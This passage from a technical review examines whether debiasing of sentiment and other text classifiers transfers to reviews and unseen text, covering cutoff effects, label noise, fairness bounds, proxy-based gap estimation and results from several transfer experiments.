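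One group may also use more restrained language for the same rating. The classifier then gives that group's positive reviews lower scores, so more of them fall below the cutoff for "positive". There is little direct evidence for this. *Examining the sentiment and emotional differences in product and service reviews* (2025) notes that few studies have examined how gender differences in emotion affect reviews.

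To test for a cutoff problem, researchers can compare the scores within each group. If the classifier still ranks a group's positive reviews above its negative ones as well as before, but labels fewer of the positive ones correctly, the cutoff is the likely cause. Setting a separate cutoff for each group could close the gap, but this requires information about each reviewer's group, and a lower cutoff also produces more false positives.

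Adjusting cutoffs to meet a different fairness criterion can open a TPR gap. In one simulation, Asiaee and Aryan chose new cutoffs for each group to restore demographic parity after the class shares changed. The parity gap fell from 0.106 to 0.020, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.029 to about 0.15.

### Different definitions of the groups

Gender labels come from the subject's pronouns in Bios, and from a profile entry or first name on Trustpilot. A method that closes the gap on Moji's strongly dialectal tweets may not close it for Black reviewers who write mostly in standard English.

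Errors in the group labels can also make a gap seem to reopen. If the errors are unrelated to the classifier's predictions,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂)

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares of each labelled group that really belong to the other group. Suppose the true gap is 0.10 on both the old and the new text. If 30% of the labels in each group are wrong on the old text, the measured gap there is only 0.04. With accurate labels on the new text, the gap appears to have more than doubled, although the classifier treats people exactly as before.

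Researchers can check this by labeling the same texts under both definitions and comparing the gaps, but this is not always possible. Sikdar and colleagues could infer a gender from the user name for about 38 million of some 80 million Amazon reviews, and someone who posts as "Kindle Customer" belongs to neither group. Human annotators agreed with 98% of a sample of the inferred genders, but they saw only the names, so their agreement doesn't show that the inferences matched the reviewers' actual genders.

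### A bound on the worst case

Instead of looking for the cause of a change, researchers can ask how bad it could get. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, assume a limit *B*_*g* on how far the distribution of texts and classes can move within each group *g*. They then find the largest unfairness that any distribution within those limits could produce. If unfairness can grow by at most *L*_*g* for each unit of change in group *g*, then

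unfairness on new text ≤ unfairness on old text + Σ *L*_*g* × *B*_*g*

For demographic parity, for example, if only the share of positive reviews changes, *L*_*g* is the difference between the group's true and false positive rates. With rates of 0.9 and 0.2 in both groups, and a change of up to 0.1 in each group's share of positive reviews, the parity gap can grow by at most 2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.14. It can grow by the full 0.14 if the shares move in opposite directions. If both rise by 0.1, the gap doesn't change. The bound is loose in such cases because it ignores the direction of each group's change.

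For equal opportunity, Chen, Raab and colleagues consider the case where the texts change but the relationship between text and correct class stays the same within each group. They bound the gap using the highest and lowest true positive rates that each group could have. If both rates could lie anywhere between 0.75 and 0.90, the bound is 0.15, even if the two rates would actually fall together.

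Unfamiliar text makes it hard to set a useful limit. One of their bounds for demographic parity measures change by how much more or less probable each text becomes. If the new domain contains many texts that would almost never occur in the old one, this measure becomes very large and the bound is too loose to be useful. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) instead limits the Wasserstein distance, which can stay small for texts that are new but similar to the old ones, though someone still has to decide how large a distance to allow.

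Chen, Raab and colleagues tested their bounds on US census data, with classifiers that predict income. When they applied classifiers from 2014 to data from 2018, the bound for demographic parity was too high but of the right order of magnitude. When they applied classifiers from one state to another, the bound was useful only for some cutoffs. They did not test text, where the distances would be harder to estimate.

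### Fair consistency regularization

An and colleagues try to keep the gap closed by training on examples from the new domain. They need the group of each new example, but not its class. The method works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on labelled examples from the old domain, with an adversary to reduce bias.
2. Use the current classifier, called the teacher, to label examples from both domains, and keep the labels it is confident about.
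3. Alter each of these examples slightly and train the classifier to give the altered version the same label.
4. Calculate the loss from this step separately for each combination of class and group, and give more weight to combinations with fewer confident labels.

If the teacher is confident about 800 positive reviews by men and 200 by women, the loss on the women's reviews gets four times the weight. Ordinary consistency training does not account for group, so it may mostly help the group that the teacher already classifies well.

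An and colleagues prove that the method transfers fairness under several assumptions. The alterations must not change the class or the group, and they must connect old and new examples within each combination of class and group, so that correct labels can spread from one domain to the other. The teacher must be wrong on less than a third of each combination, with similar error rates across them. The resulting bound is

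equalized odds gap ≤ [2 / (*c* − 1)] × (γ + μ + *c* × *R*)

where *c* measures how well the alterations connect the examples and must be above 3, γ is the largest difference between the teacher's error rates, μ is how often the classifier may disagree with the teacher, and *R* is the highest share of examples in any combination whose label changes after an alteration. With *c* = 5, γ = μ = 0.05 and *R* = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.10.

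The proof also assumes that no example could belong to two groups. This is unrealistic for reviews, because either a man or a woman could write "Works well, fast delivery". Suitable alterations are also hard to find for text. Cropping a photograph leaves the person's race unchanged, but changing "goin" to "going" in a tweet alters the dialect.

The experiments used images and census tables. One experiment trained classifiers to recognize gender in one collection of face photographs and tested them on another, with race as the protected attribute. The table gives accuracy in percent and the equalized odds gap in points.

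| Training | Old faces, accuracy | Gap | New faces, accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 4.8 | 74.5 | 9.9 |
| Adversarial | 93.2 | 2.4 | 74.4 | 9.8 |
| Adversarial, ordinary consistency | 96.6 | 2.2 | 83.9 | 9.3 |
| Adversarial, fair consistency | 96.1 | 2.6 | 85.5 | 5.7 |

Adversarial training halved the gap on the old faces but made almost no difference on the new ones. Fair consistency training reduced the gap on the new faces to 5.7 points, still more than twice the gap on the old ones. When the only alterations were cropping and flipping, the gap was 4.3 points but accuracy was just 77.3%, so the choice of alterations affected accuracy more than fairness.

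### Accuracy can carry over without fairness

Ordinary consistency training raised accuracy on the new faces by more than 9 points but hardly changed the gap. Overall accuracy depends mostly on the largest groups. If men write 80% of the positive reviews, a classifier that recognizes 94% of theirs and 74% of women's still recognizes 90% overall.

The features that help a classifier work on new text sometimes also cause the unfairness. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) compared detectors of AI-written text. Detectors that caught more text from unfamiliar AI models also tended to flag formal human writing as AI-written more often, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between detection and fairness. To catch 90% of the text from unfamiliar AI models, one detector had to flag 69% of the formal human writing from other sources. The comparison left out 20 detectors that did badly on both measures,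 which probably makes the correlation look stronger. The groups compared were styles of writing, so the result may not apply to gender or age.

### Estimating a gap with few or no group labels

If the new text has no group labels, researchers can label a random sample. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, calculates that it takes about 11,900 labelled examples to be 95% confident that a measured gap of 0.05 is not due to chance. This figure is very conservative because it assumes the largest possible variance. For two equally large groups with true positive rates around 80%, the usual normal approximation gives about 1,000 examples. Only texts from the class being measured count towards this total, so researchers would need to label about 2,000 reviews if half were positive.

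When class labels are scarce but the groups are known, unlabelled texts can help estimate the gap. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) use a small labelled sample to learn how reliable the classifier's confidence is in each group, then apply this to the unlabelled examples. Their estimates were more accurate than those from the labelled sample alone. Asiaee and Aryan can estimate performance without any new class labels, but only if the texts within each class and group have not changed, in which case the TPR gap has not changed either.

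With no group labels at all, researchers have to rely on proxies such as names. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that proxies generally cannot determine the TPR gap and show how to calculate the range of possible values. For example, suppose a classifier produces these results on positive reviews, and outside data tell us how many of the reviewers are women:

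| Reviewer's name | Reviews | By women | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually female | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Usually male | 100 | 5 | 90 |

We don't know which reviews the women wrote. The classifier may have recognized as few as 75 of the women's 100 reviews and 95 of the men's, or 85 of each, so the gap could be anything from 0 to 20 points, even though the names indicate gender correctly 95% of the time. In practice, outside data usually give the share of women among everyone with a given name, rather than among those with that name who wrote positive reviews, which can widen the range further.

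Further assumptions narrow the range. The gap is 9.0 points if recognition depends only on the name and 11.1 points if recognition depends only on gender. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) shows that, under certain conditions, the true gap lies between two estimates of this kind. Checking those conditions requires at least some true group labels.

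Treating the guesses as facts can rank models in the wrong order. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) predicted race from last names in the COMPAS data on reoffending. The measured disparity was as low as 0.02 when the true one was above 0.10, and random forests looked fairer than decision trees when the opposite was true. To correct for this, they combine three proxies and estimate each one's error rates from how often the proxies agree. The proxies can be quite inaccurate, but their errors should be independent given the true group. Two proxies that both read the review text would probably fail this condition.

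*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) cites earlier research reporting that a more accurate proxy does not necessarily give a better estimate of the gap. It proposes quantification instead, which estimates a group's share of a set of people without trying to classify each person correctly. For example, suppose a classifier recognizes 900 of 1,000 positive reviews, and women wrote an estimated 45% of the recognized reviews and 60% of the missed ones. The estimated true positive rate is then 405 / 465, or 87%, for women's reviews and 495 / 535, or 93%, for men's.

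Partial labels, such as those from user profiles, also need care. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tests labels that are missing at random and labels that are missing non-randomly. It compares the effect of missing labels with the difference between two runs with complete labels but different random seeds. If the two are similar in size, the missing labels may have had no real effect.

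## Experiments on transfer to reviews and other unseen text

None of the studies below trains a classifier on standard sentiment data and then measures demographic gaps on reviews from a source not in its training data. Some measure accuracy on unseen text but have no group labels for it. Others measure gaps only after more training on the new task. Together they give some idea of how debiasing might carry over to reviews, and they help in designing a better test.

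### A sound transfer test

A transfer test should find out whether debiasing on one kind of text makes a classifier fairer on another, with no further training in between. It could work as follows:

1. Train an undebiased baseline and the debiased classifiers on the source text, with the same encoder and several random seeds.
2. Choose every setting, including the debiasing strength, on validation data from the source.
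3. Freeze the encoder, the prediction layer, any removal step and the cutoffs.
4. Run all the classifiers on held-out source text and on the new text. Use the new text's class and group labels only for scoring.
5. Report the true positive rate for each class and group on both kinds of text.

The baseline's gap on the new text matters as much as the debiased classifier's. Suppose debiasing reduces the gap from 12 to 5 points on the source text, and the debiased classifier has a gap of 7 points on the new text. If the baseline has a gap of 9 there, debiasing removed 7 points on the source text but only 2 on the new text. If the baseline has a gap of 20, debiasing removed 13 points and worked better on the new text than on the old. The share of the benefit that carries over is

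[Gap(baseline, new) − Gap(debiased, new)] / [Gap(baseline, source) − Gap(debiased, source)]

which is 29% in the first case and 186% in the second. This ratio becomes unstable when the benefit on the source text is small, so researchers should also report the two differences themselves, with intervals.

A debiased classifier may do better on new text for reasons unrelated to the protected attribute. For example, an adversary makes training harder, which can reduce overfitting no matter what the adversary predicts. To check for this, researchers can run the same method with randomly shuffled group labels. If that version narrows the gap between groups on the new text just as much, the group information didn't cause the improvement. Researchers can also debias another classifier directly on the new text to see how much improvement was possible.

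Text from another site usually differs in its authors, topics and rating habits at once. To find out which change caused a failure, researchers have to make the changes one at a time, for instance by first testing on new authors from the same site.

### Specifying the test for sentiment

The classes in the training data and the reviews have to match. Tweets labelled happy or sad have no neutral class, so for a classifier trained on them it makes sense to count one- and two-star reviews as negative and four- and five-star reviews as positive, and to leave out three-star reviews. If the training data has a neutral class, three-star reviews can fill it. Researchers should then repeat the test with only one- and five-star reviews, because a gap that disappears in this narrower test probably comes from borderline ratings. When both sources use five stars, the classifier can keep all five classes,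 but a two-class version is still a useful check, since customers of different sites may use the stars differently.

Matching the star ratings doesn't make the tasks identical. Someone might tweet "I miss this restaurant so much" with a crying emoji and also give the restaurant five stars.

The groups have to match too, which rules out some obvious pairs of datasets:

| Source | New text | Groups that researchers can compare |
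|---|---|---|
| Moji | Trustpilot | None directly, because Moji has dialect labels and Trustpilot has gender, age and location |
| Trustpilot in one country | Trustpilot in another country | Gender and age |
| Trustpilot | Amazon or Yelp | Gender |

To compare dialects in reviews, researchers would have to use Blodgett and colleagues' statistical model, which was trained on tweets. If people write reviews in more standard English, few reviews would reach the 80% cutoff used for Moji.

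Moving from Trustpilot to Amazon or Yelp looks like the most practical way to test transfer to a new site, but Trustpilot's gender labels come mostly from profiles, while Sikdar and colleagues inferred theirs from Amazon user names. Inferring gender from names on both sites would make the labels more alike but probably less accurate.

Gaps between groups can be small on reviews, so the test needs many reviews. Lyu, He and Li (2020) report in *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* that an ordinary BERT classifier correctly rated 83.7% of women's US Trustpilot reviews and 85.3% of men's. If the true positive rates for a class are around 90%, measuring the gap to within 1 point takes about 7,000 reviews of that class from each group. Negative reviews would usually run out first. Comparing a debiased classifier with the baseline on the same reviews takes fewer reviews.

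The gap in the source text is so small that debiasing may have nothing to correct. Researchers could create a larger gap by skewing the training reviews as Moji's tweets are skewed, for example so that women write 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones. The new reviews should keep their natural wording and ratings. This version would test whether a correction for an artificial shortcut carries over to the new reviews, so researchers should run it in addition to the test on unskewed reviews.

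### New authors

The best evidence is for new authors on a familiar site, but little of it concerns reviews. In Shao and colleagues' Stack Exchange experiments, all the test authors were new. Removing group information sharply reduced the gap between reputation groups but had little effect on the gender gap.

The Amazon reviews dataset in WILDS directly tests classifiers on text by new authors but has no demographic labels. Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO, which focused on the worst-served reviewers in the training data, and with two methods that look for features that work across all reviewers. None of the three alternatives improved 10th-percentile accuracy on unseen reviewers, so helping the worst-served reviewers in training evidently need not help the worst-served new reviewers.

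Li and colleagues had a related worry about sentiment classifiers. A powerful model might learn to recognize individual reviewers and use their general disposition to guess their ratings, which would fail with new reviewers. They trained a neural network on Trustpilot with adversaries for gender, age and location, and measured its F1 score and how accurately the networks that served as adversaries could recover each attribute from test reviews:

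| | Ordinary training | Three adversaries | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, F1 | 40.1 | 40.2 | – |
| Age recovered | 65.3% | 61.8% | 57.8% |
| Gender recovered | 66.9% | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| Location recovered | 53.4% | 28.1% | 20.0% |

By this measure, adversarial training hid gender almost completely without reducing performance. A newly trained network might recover more, as one did in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment. Li and colleagues did not report how well the classifier worked for each group, and their training and test reviews came from the same collection. They describe ordinary cross-validation, with no step to keep each reviewer's texts together, so the experiment doesn't resolve their concern about new reviewers.

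Lyu and colleagues do report accuracy by group, again on reviews from the same collection as the training data. Their method adds random noise to the representation, so that someone who intercepts it learns less about the author. These are the averages over five runs, in percent:

| Training | Women | Men | Under 34 | Over 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.7 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| Adversarial | 85.0 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 84.9 |
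| With noise | 85.9 | 86.4 | 86.1 | 86.4 |

Both methods narrowed the gender gap and slightly widened the age gap. The test set has only 2,767 reviews, 37% of them by women, so chance would typically move the gender gap by about 1.4 points, nearly as much as the original gap of 1.6 points. The most common rating makes up 79% of the reviews, so overall accuracy could hide larger gaps in the rarer ratings.

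### New topics and platforms

None of these studies changes only the topic, although data for such a test exist. *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Aguirre and Dredze, 2023) uses Trustpilot reviews labeled for gender, age and topic. Researchers could, for example, train a sentiment classifier on fashion and gaming reviews and test it on hotel reviews.

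There are more experiments on new platforms, but they mostly measure accuracy. The out-of-domain test by Li and colleagues concerns part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. They first trained a tagger on general web text, then on 600 sentences from Trustpilot, with or without adversaries for gender and age. Finally, they tested it on African American English from three sources, without any adaptation. The figures are accuracies in percent:

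| Test text | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, women | 90.9 | 92.2 |
| Trustpilot, men | 91.1 | 92.1 |
| Trustpilot, over 45 | 91.4 | 92.3 |
| Trustpilot, under 35 | 89.9 | 92.0 |
| Song lyrics | 73.7 | 80.5 |
| Subtitles | 81.4 | 85.8 |
| Tweets | 59.9 | 65.4 |

On Trustpilot, adversarial training reduced the age gap from 1.5 to 0.3 points and improved accuracy for every group. On the new text, accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points. This helps speakers of a dialect on which the ordinary tagger did badly, but the new text has no age or gender labels, so the result does not show whether the age gap stayed small.

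It is also odd that hiding age and gender helped so much with dialect. Li and colleagues suspect that the adversaries reduced overfitting, which seems plausible with 600 training sentences. A run with shuffled group labels would test this explanation.

*UNMASK* includes a test of transfer from film reviews to other text. A language model proposes surface patterns as small programs, such as one that checks for the word "terrible". Statistical tests keep the patterns associated with a particular class. The researchers then edit texts to remove each pattern and count it as a shortcut only if the classifier's prediction changes. They use the confirmed patterns in place of group labels to debias the classifier.

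With a BERT classifier trained on IMDB film reviews, the statistical tests kept patterns such as "excellent" and "crap". None of the eight patterns that they could test with edits turned out to be a shortcut, which makes sense because such words are real evidence of sentiment. The researchers debiased the classifier on those patterns anyway, with these accuracies in percent:

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 (film reviews) | Yelp | Tweets |
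|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.1 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
| Retraining the last layer on balanced groups | 91.9 | 89.0 | 90.7 | 75.3 |
| Penalizing reliance on the patterns | 92.0 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 80.1 |
| LEACE | 72.2 | 84.2 | 79.9 | 62.8 |

Retraining the last layer barely affected accuracy on IMDB but lowered it by almost 4 points on tweets, a side effect that would not have shown up in a test on familiar text. LEACE did badly on every dataset, probably because it removed much of the sentiment along with these patterns. All the figures come from a single run, so differences of a point mean little.

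This experiment deals with general shortcuts in sentiment, not gaps between men and women or between dialects. *UNMASK* comes closer to demographic bias in its tests on toxic comments, where several of the patterns it found were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation. Retraining the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on those comments from 59.0% to 71.8%, more than any other method did. But the same method was no better than ordinary training at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A method's success on toxic comments would therefore be a poor predictor of its success on reviews.

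*Amplifying, Not Learning* provides the most discouraging evidence. It tested six kinds of intervention on AI-text detectors that wrongly flag formal human writing. None consistently reduced the false flags and still let the detectors recognize text from unfamiliar AI models.

Some interventions preserved detection but didn't fix the bias. With LEACE, a detector's false-flag rate on formal student essays rose by 10.7 percentage points at a cutoff that caught 90% of familiar AI text. Others damaged detection as well. Adversarial training lowered one detector's score on text from unfamiliar AI models from 0.76 to 0.16, and false flags on journalism rose from 21% to 32%.

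Results also varied by encoder. With one encoder, training methods designed to find features common to all the AI models reduced false flags on student essays from 4.6% to 4.0%. With a second, the score on unfamiliar models fell from 0.87 to 0.10. With a third, false flags on journalism rose from 34% to 77%.

According to the paper, the detectors rely on how predictable a text is. This signal works on unfamiliar AI models, but formal human writing is predictable too. Removing the signal therefore removes what lets the detectors generalize. Sentiment classifiers may not have this problem, because they should have better evidence than the reviewer's gender for whether a review is positive, and so should be able to do without it. The paper also reports that its removal method reduced gender bias on Bios with all three encoders, although it had barely reduced the false flags on student essays.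 The problem is more likely to return where group and class are hard to separate, perhaps with dialect words that also express emotion.

### Debiasing first, then training on a new task

Developers often adapt someone else's trained encoder to their own task. If the effects of debiasing lasted through this step, one team could debias an encoder and everyone else could benefit without collecting group labels. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested this with RoBERTa in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They debiased the model on a source task, replaced its prediction layer, and trained the whole model on a target task with no further debiasing.

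The table compares this with three alternatives. Lower figures are better, but the rows use different measures of bias:

| Source and target | Target only, ordinary | Source then target, ordinary | Debiased on source | Debiased on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Bios, then the other half | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Bios, then working out whom a pronoun refers to | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |
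| Stormfront posts, then Gab posts (hate speech) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab posts, then Stormfront posts (hate speech) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Toxic tweets, then another set of toxic tweets | 21.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 22.5 |

The Bios row gives the average TPR gap between men and women, in points. The pronoun row gives the difference in F1 between sentences that match gender stereotypes and sentences that go against them. The hate speech rows give the sum of the differences in false positive rates between identity terms in template sentences. The last row gives the percentage of African American English tweets that the classifier wrongly flagged, assuming all the test tweets were harmless.

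Most of the apparent transfer on Bios came from the additional training. Training on the first half of the data without debiasing reduced the gap by 1.2 points, and debiasing reduced it by only another 0.6 points, about the same as the variation between runs. Direct debiasing reduced it by 4.2 points. Occupation prediction was also never a new task in these experiments, because the model had always trained on other Bios biographies first.

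When Bios was the source for the pronoun task, starting from a debiased model was better than starting from an ordinary one, but skipping Bios altogether was better than either. A developer who compared only the two models trained on Bios would miss the better option.

On hate speech, additional training again accounts for more of the improvement than debiasing does. The toxic tweets provide the strongest evidence for transfer. Ordinary training on the source changed almost nothing, while debiasing on the source reduced false flags by another 2 points. Debiasing on the target made the problem slightly worse. These tasks involve bias triggered by identity terms or dialect in abuse detection, so they are only indirect evidence about sentiment in reviews.

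Jin and colleagues froze the debiased encoder and trained only a new prediction layer, but this did not consistently reduce bias. On the toxic tweets, false flags rose from 18.8% to 35.2%, and accuracy on the target fell from 91.2% to 83.3%. They suggest that a frozen encoder is less expressive and so more likely to rely on simple, misleading cues. When the target was Gab, freezing reduced bias but also made the classifier less accurate.

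### Borrowing group labels from another task

Aguirre and Dredze train on both tasks at once instead. Only the auxiliary task has group labels, and the two tasks share an encoder. Training minimizes

*L*(target) + *L*(auxiliary) + λ × ε(auxiliary)

where *L* is the classification loss. The penalty ε measures departures from equalized odds. It compares how often each true class receives each prediction in every pair of groups and takes the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. An ε of 0 means that all groups have the same rates, and an ε of 0.95 means that one rate is 2.6 times as high in one group as in another.

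They tested this on Trustpilot with groups that combine gender and age. One version of the sentiment classifier borrowed its group labels from the task of predicting a review's topic. Another used only one attribute from each task, such as gender from one and age from the other. All columns except ε are F1 scores:

| Training for sentiment | All | ε | Women under 35 | Women over 45 | Men under 35 | Men over 45 |
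|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 0.95 | 87.1 | 83.9 | 83.1 | 84.6 |
| With its own group labels | 85.6 | 0.77 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| With borrowed group labels | 83.6 | 0.65 | 85.5 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.7 |
| One attribute from each task | 84.1 | 0.58 | 86.0 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

The classifier with borrowed labels did better on ε than the one with its own labels. But its F1 scores fell in all four groups, while the classifier with its own labels improved in three, including the group with the lowest F1 under ordinary training. The classifier with its own labels also had the smallest F1 gap between the best- and worst-served groups.

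The two measures can disagree because ε depends on a single ratio, which may involve a rare error. If a classifier mistook 1% of one group's and 2.6% of another's positive reviews for negative, ε would be about 0.95. Most people would care more about a 10-point difference in how often the classifier recognizes positive reviews.

Aguirre and Dredze also tried to make a sentiment classifier for tweets fairer across dialects by borrowing labels from unrelated tasks:

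| Training for sentiment in tweets | F1 | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.4 | 0.33 |
| With its own dialect labels | 76.5 | 0.28 |
| Borrowing from hate speech | 75.5 | 0.28 |
| Borrowing from Trustpilot sentiment | 76.3 | 0.23 |
| Borrowing from Trustpilot topics | 75.7 | 0.23 |
| Borrowing from predicting deaths in hospital | 75.8 | 0.25 |
| Borrowing from diagnoses in medical records | 75.2 | 0.32 |

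Aguirre and Dredze conclude that fairness can transfer between quite different domains. But the Trustpilot labels cover gender and age, and the hospital labels cover only gender. A penalty on gender gaps in hospital notes seems unlikely to teach a classifier about dialect. The penalty more likely has a general effect on training, which they suggest is part of the reason for the transfer.

The selection rule probably also helped the models with a fairness penalty. Aguirre and Dredze picked the one with the lowest ε among those that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's performance, but they picked the ordinary model for its F1 alone. The rule also requires group labels for the target task, which the method is supposed to do without, and they acknowledge this limitation. A fairer comparison would choose every model by its results on the auxiliary task's groups.

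The benefit disappeared when they trained on the two tasks one after the other, as Jin and colleagues did. Both studies also used labelled examples from the target task for training, so their results don't show what a frozen classifier would do on reviews from a new site.

### Race directions in prompted models

Prompted models allow a stricter test, because researchers can calculate an edit on one decision and apply it unchanged to another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) did this with two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit invented applicants to a university or hire them for a job. The only sign of race was the applicant's name.

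They searched for a set of directions in the model's internal state that carries race. If copying this part of the state from one applicant to another changes the decision in the same way as swapping their names, the directions fit. In Gemma, they used 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. To debias a decision, they replaced that part with its average over many applicants:

*h*′ = *h* − *Ph* + *Ph̄*

where *h* is the internal state, *h̄* its average and *P* the projection onto the race directions.

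Their bias score compares Gemma's decisions on identical qualifications with names from four racial groups. It is 0 if the decision never depends on the name and 50 if two groups are always accepted and two always rejected. On admissions, where the directions came from, averaging reduced the score from 13.5 to 5.8. Nguyen and Tan then applied directions from admissions to three new settings:

| New setting | Bias, unmodified | Race directions averaged | Random directions removed | Change in acceptance rate from averaging |
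|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | +4 points |
| Admissions, with the profile as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | −37 points |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 | +21 points |

Debiasing appeared to transfer to hiring, where acceptance rates for the four groups ended up within 2 points of each other. But removing 500 random directions also cut the bias score by almost half, so much of the improvement may have little to do with race.

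Turning the profile into a bulleted list caused a worse failure. The bias score fell, but only because Gemma's acceptance rate dropped from 41% to less than 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the race directions reduced bias about as much as averaging the model's entire state at that layer, which brought the score down to 5.1. In Llama, the edits did not meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

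A change of prompt format can therefore matter more than a change of task. Anyone using such an edit for sentiment classification would have to test it on each prompt format and each source of reviews, and check both the gap and the share of reviews that the model labels positive.
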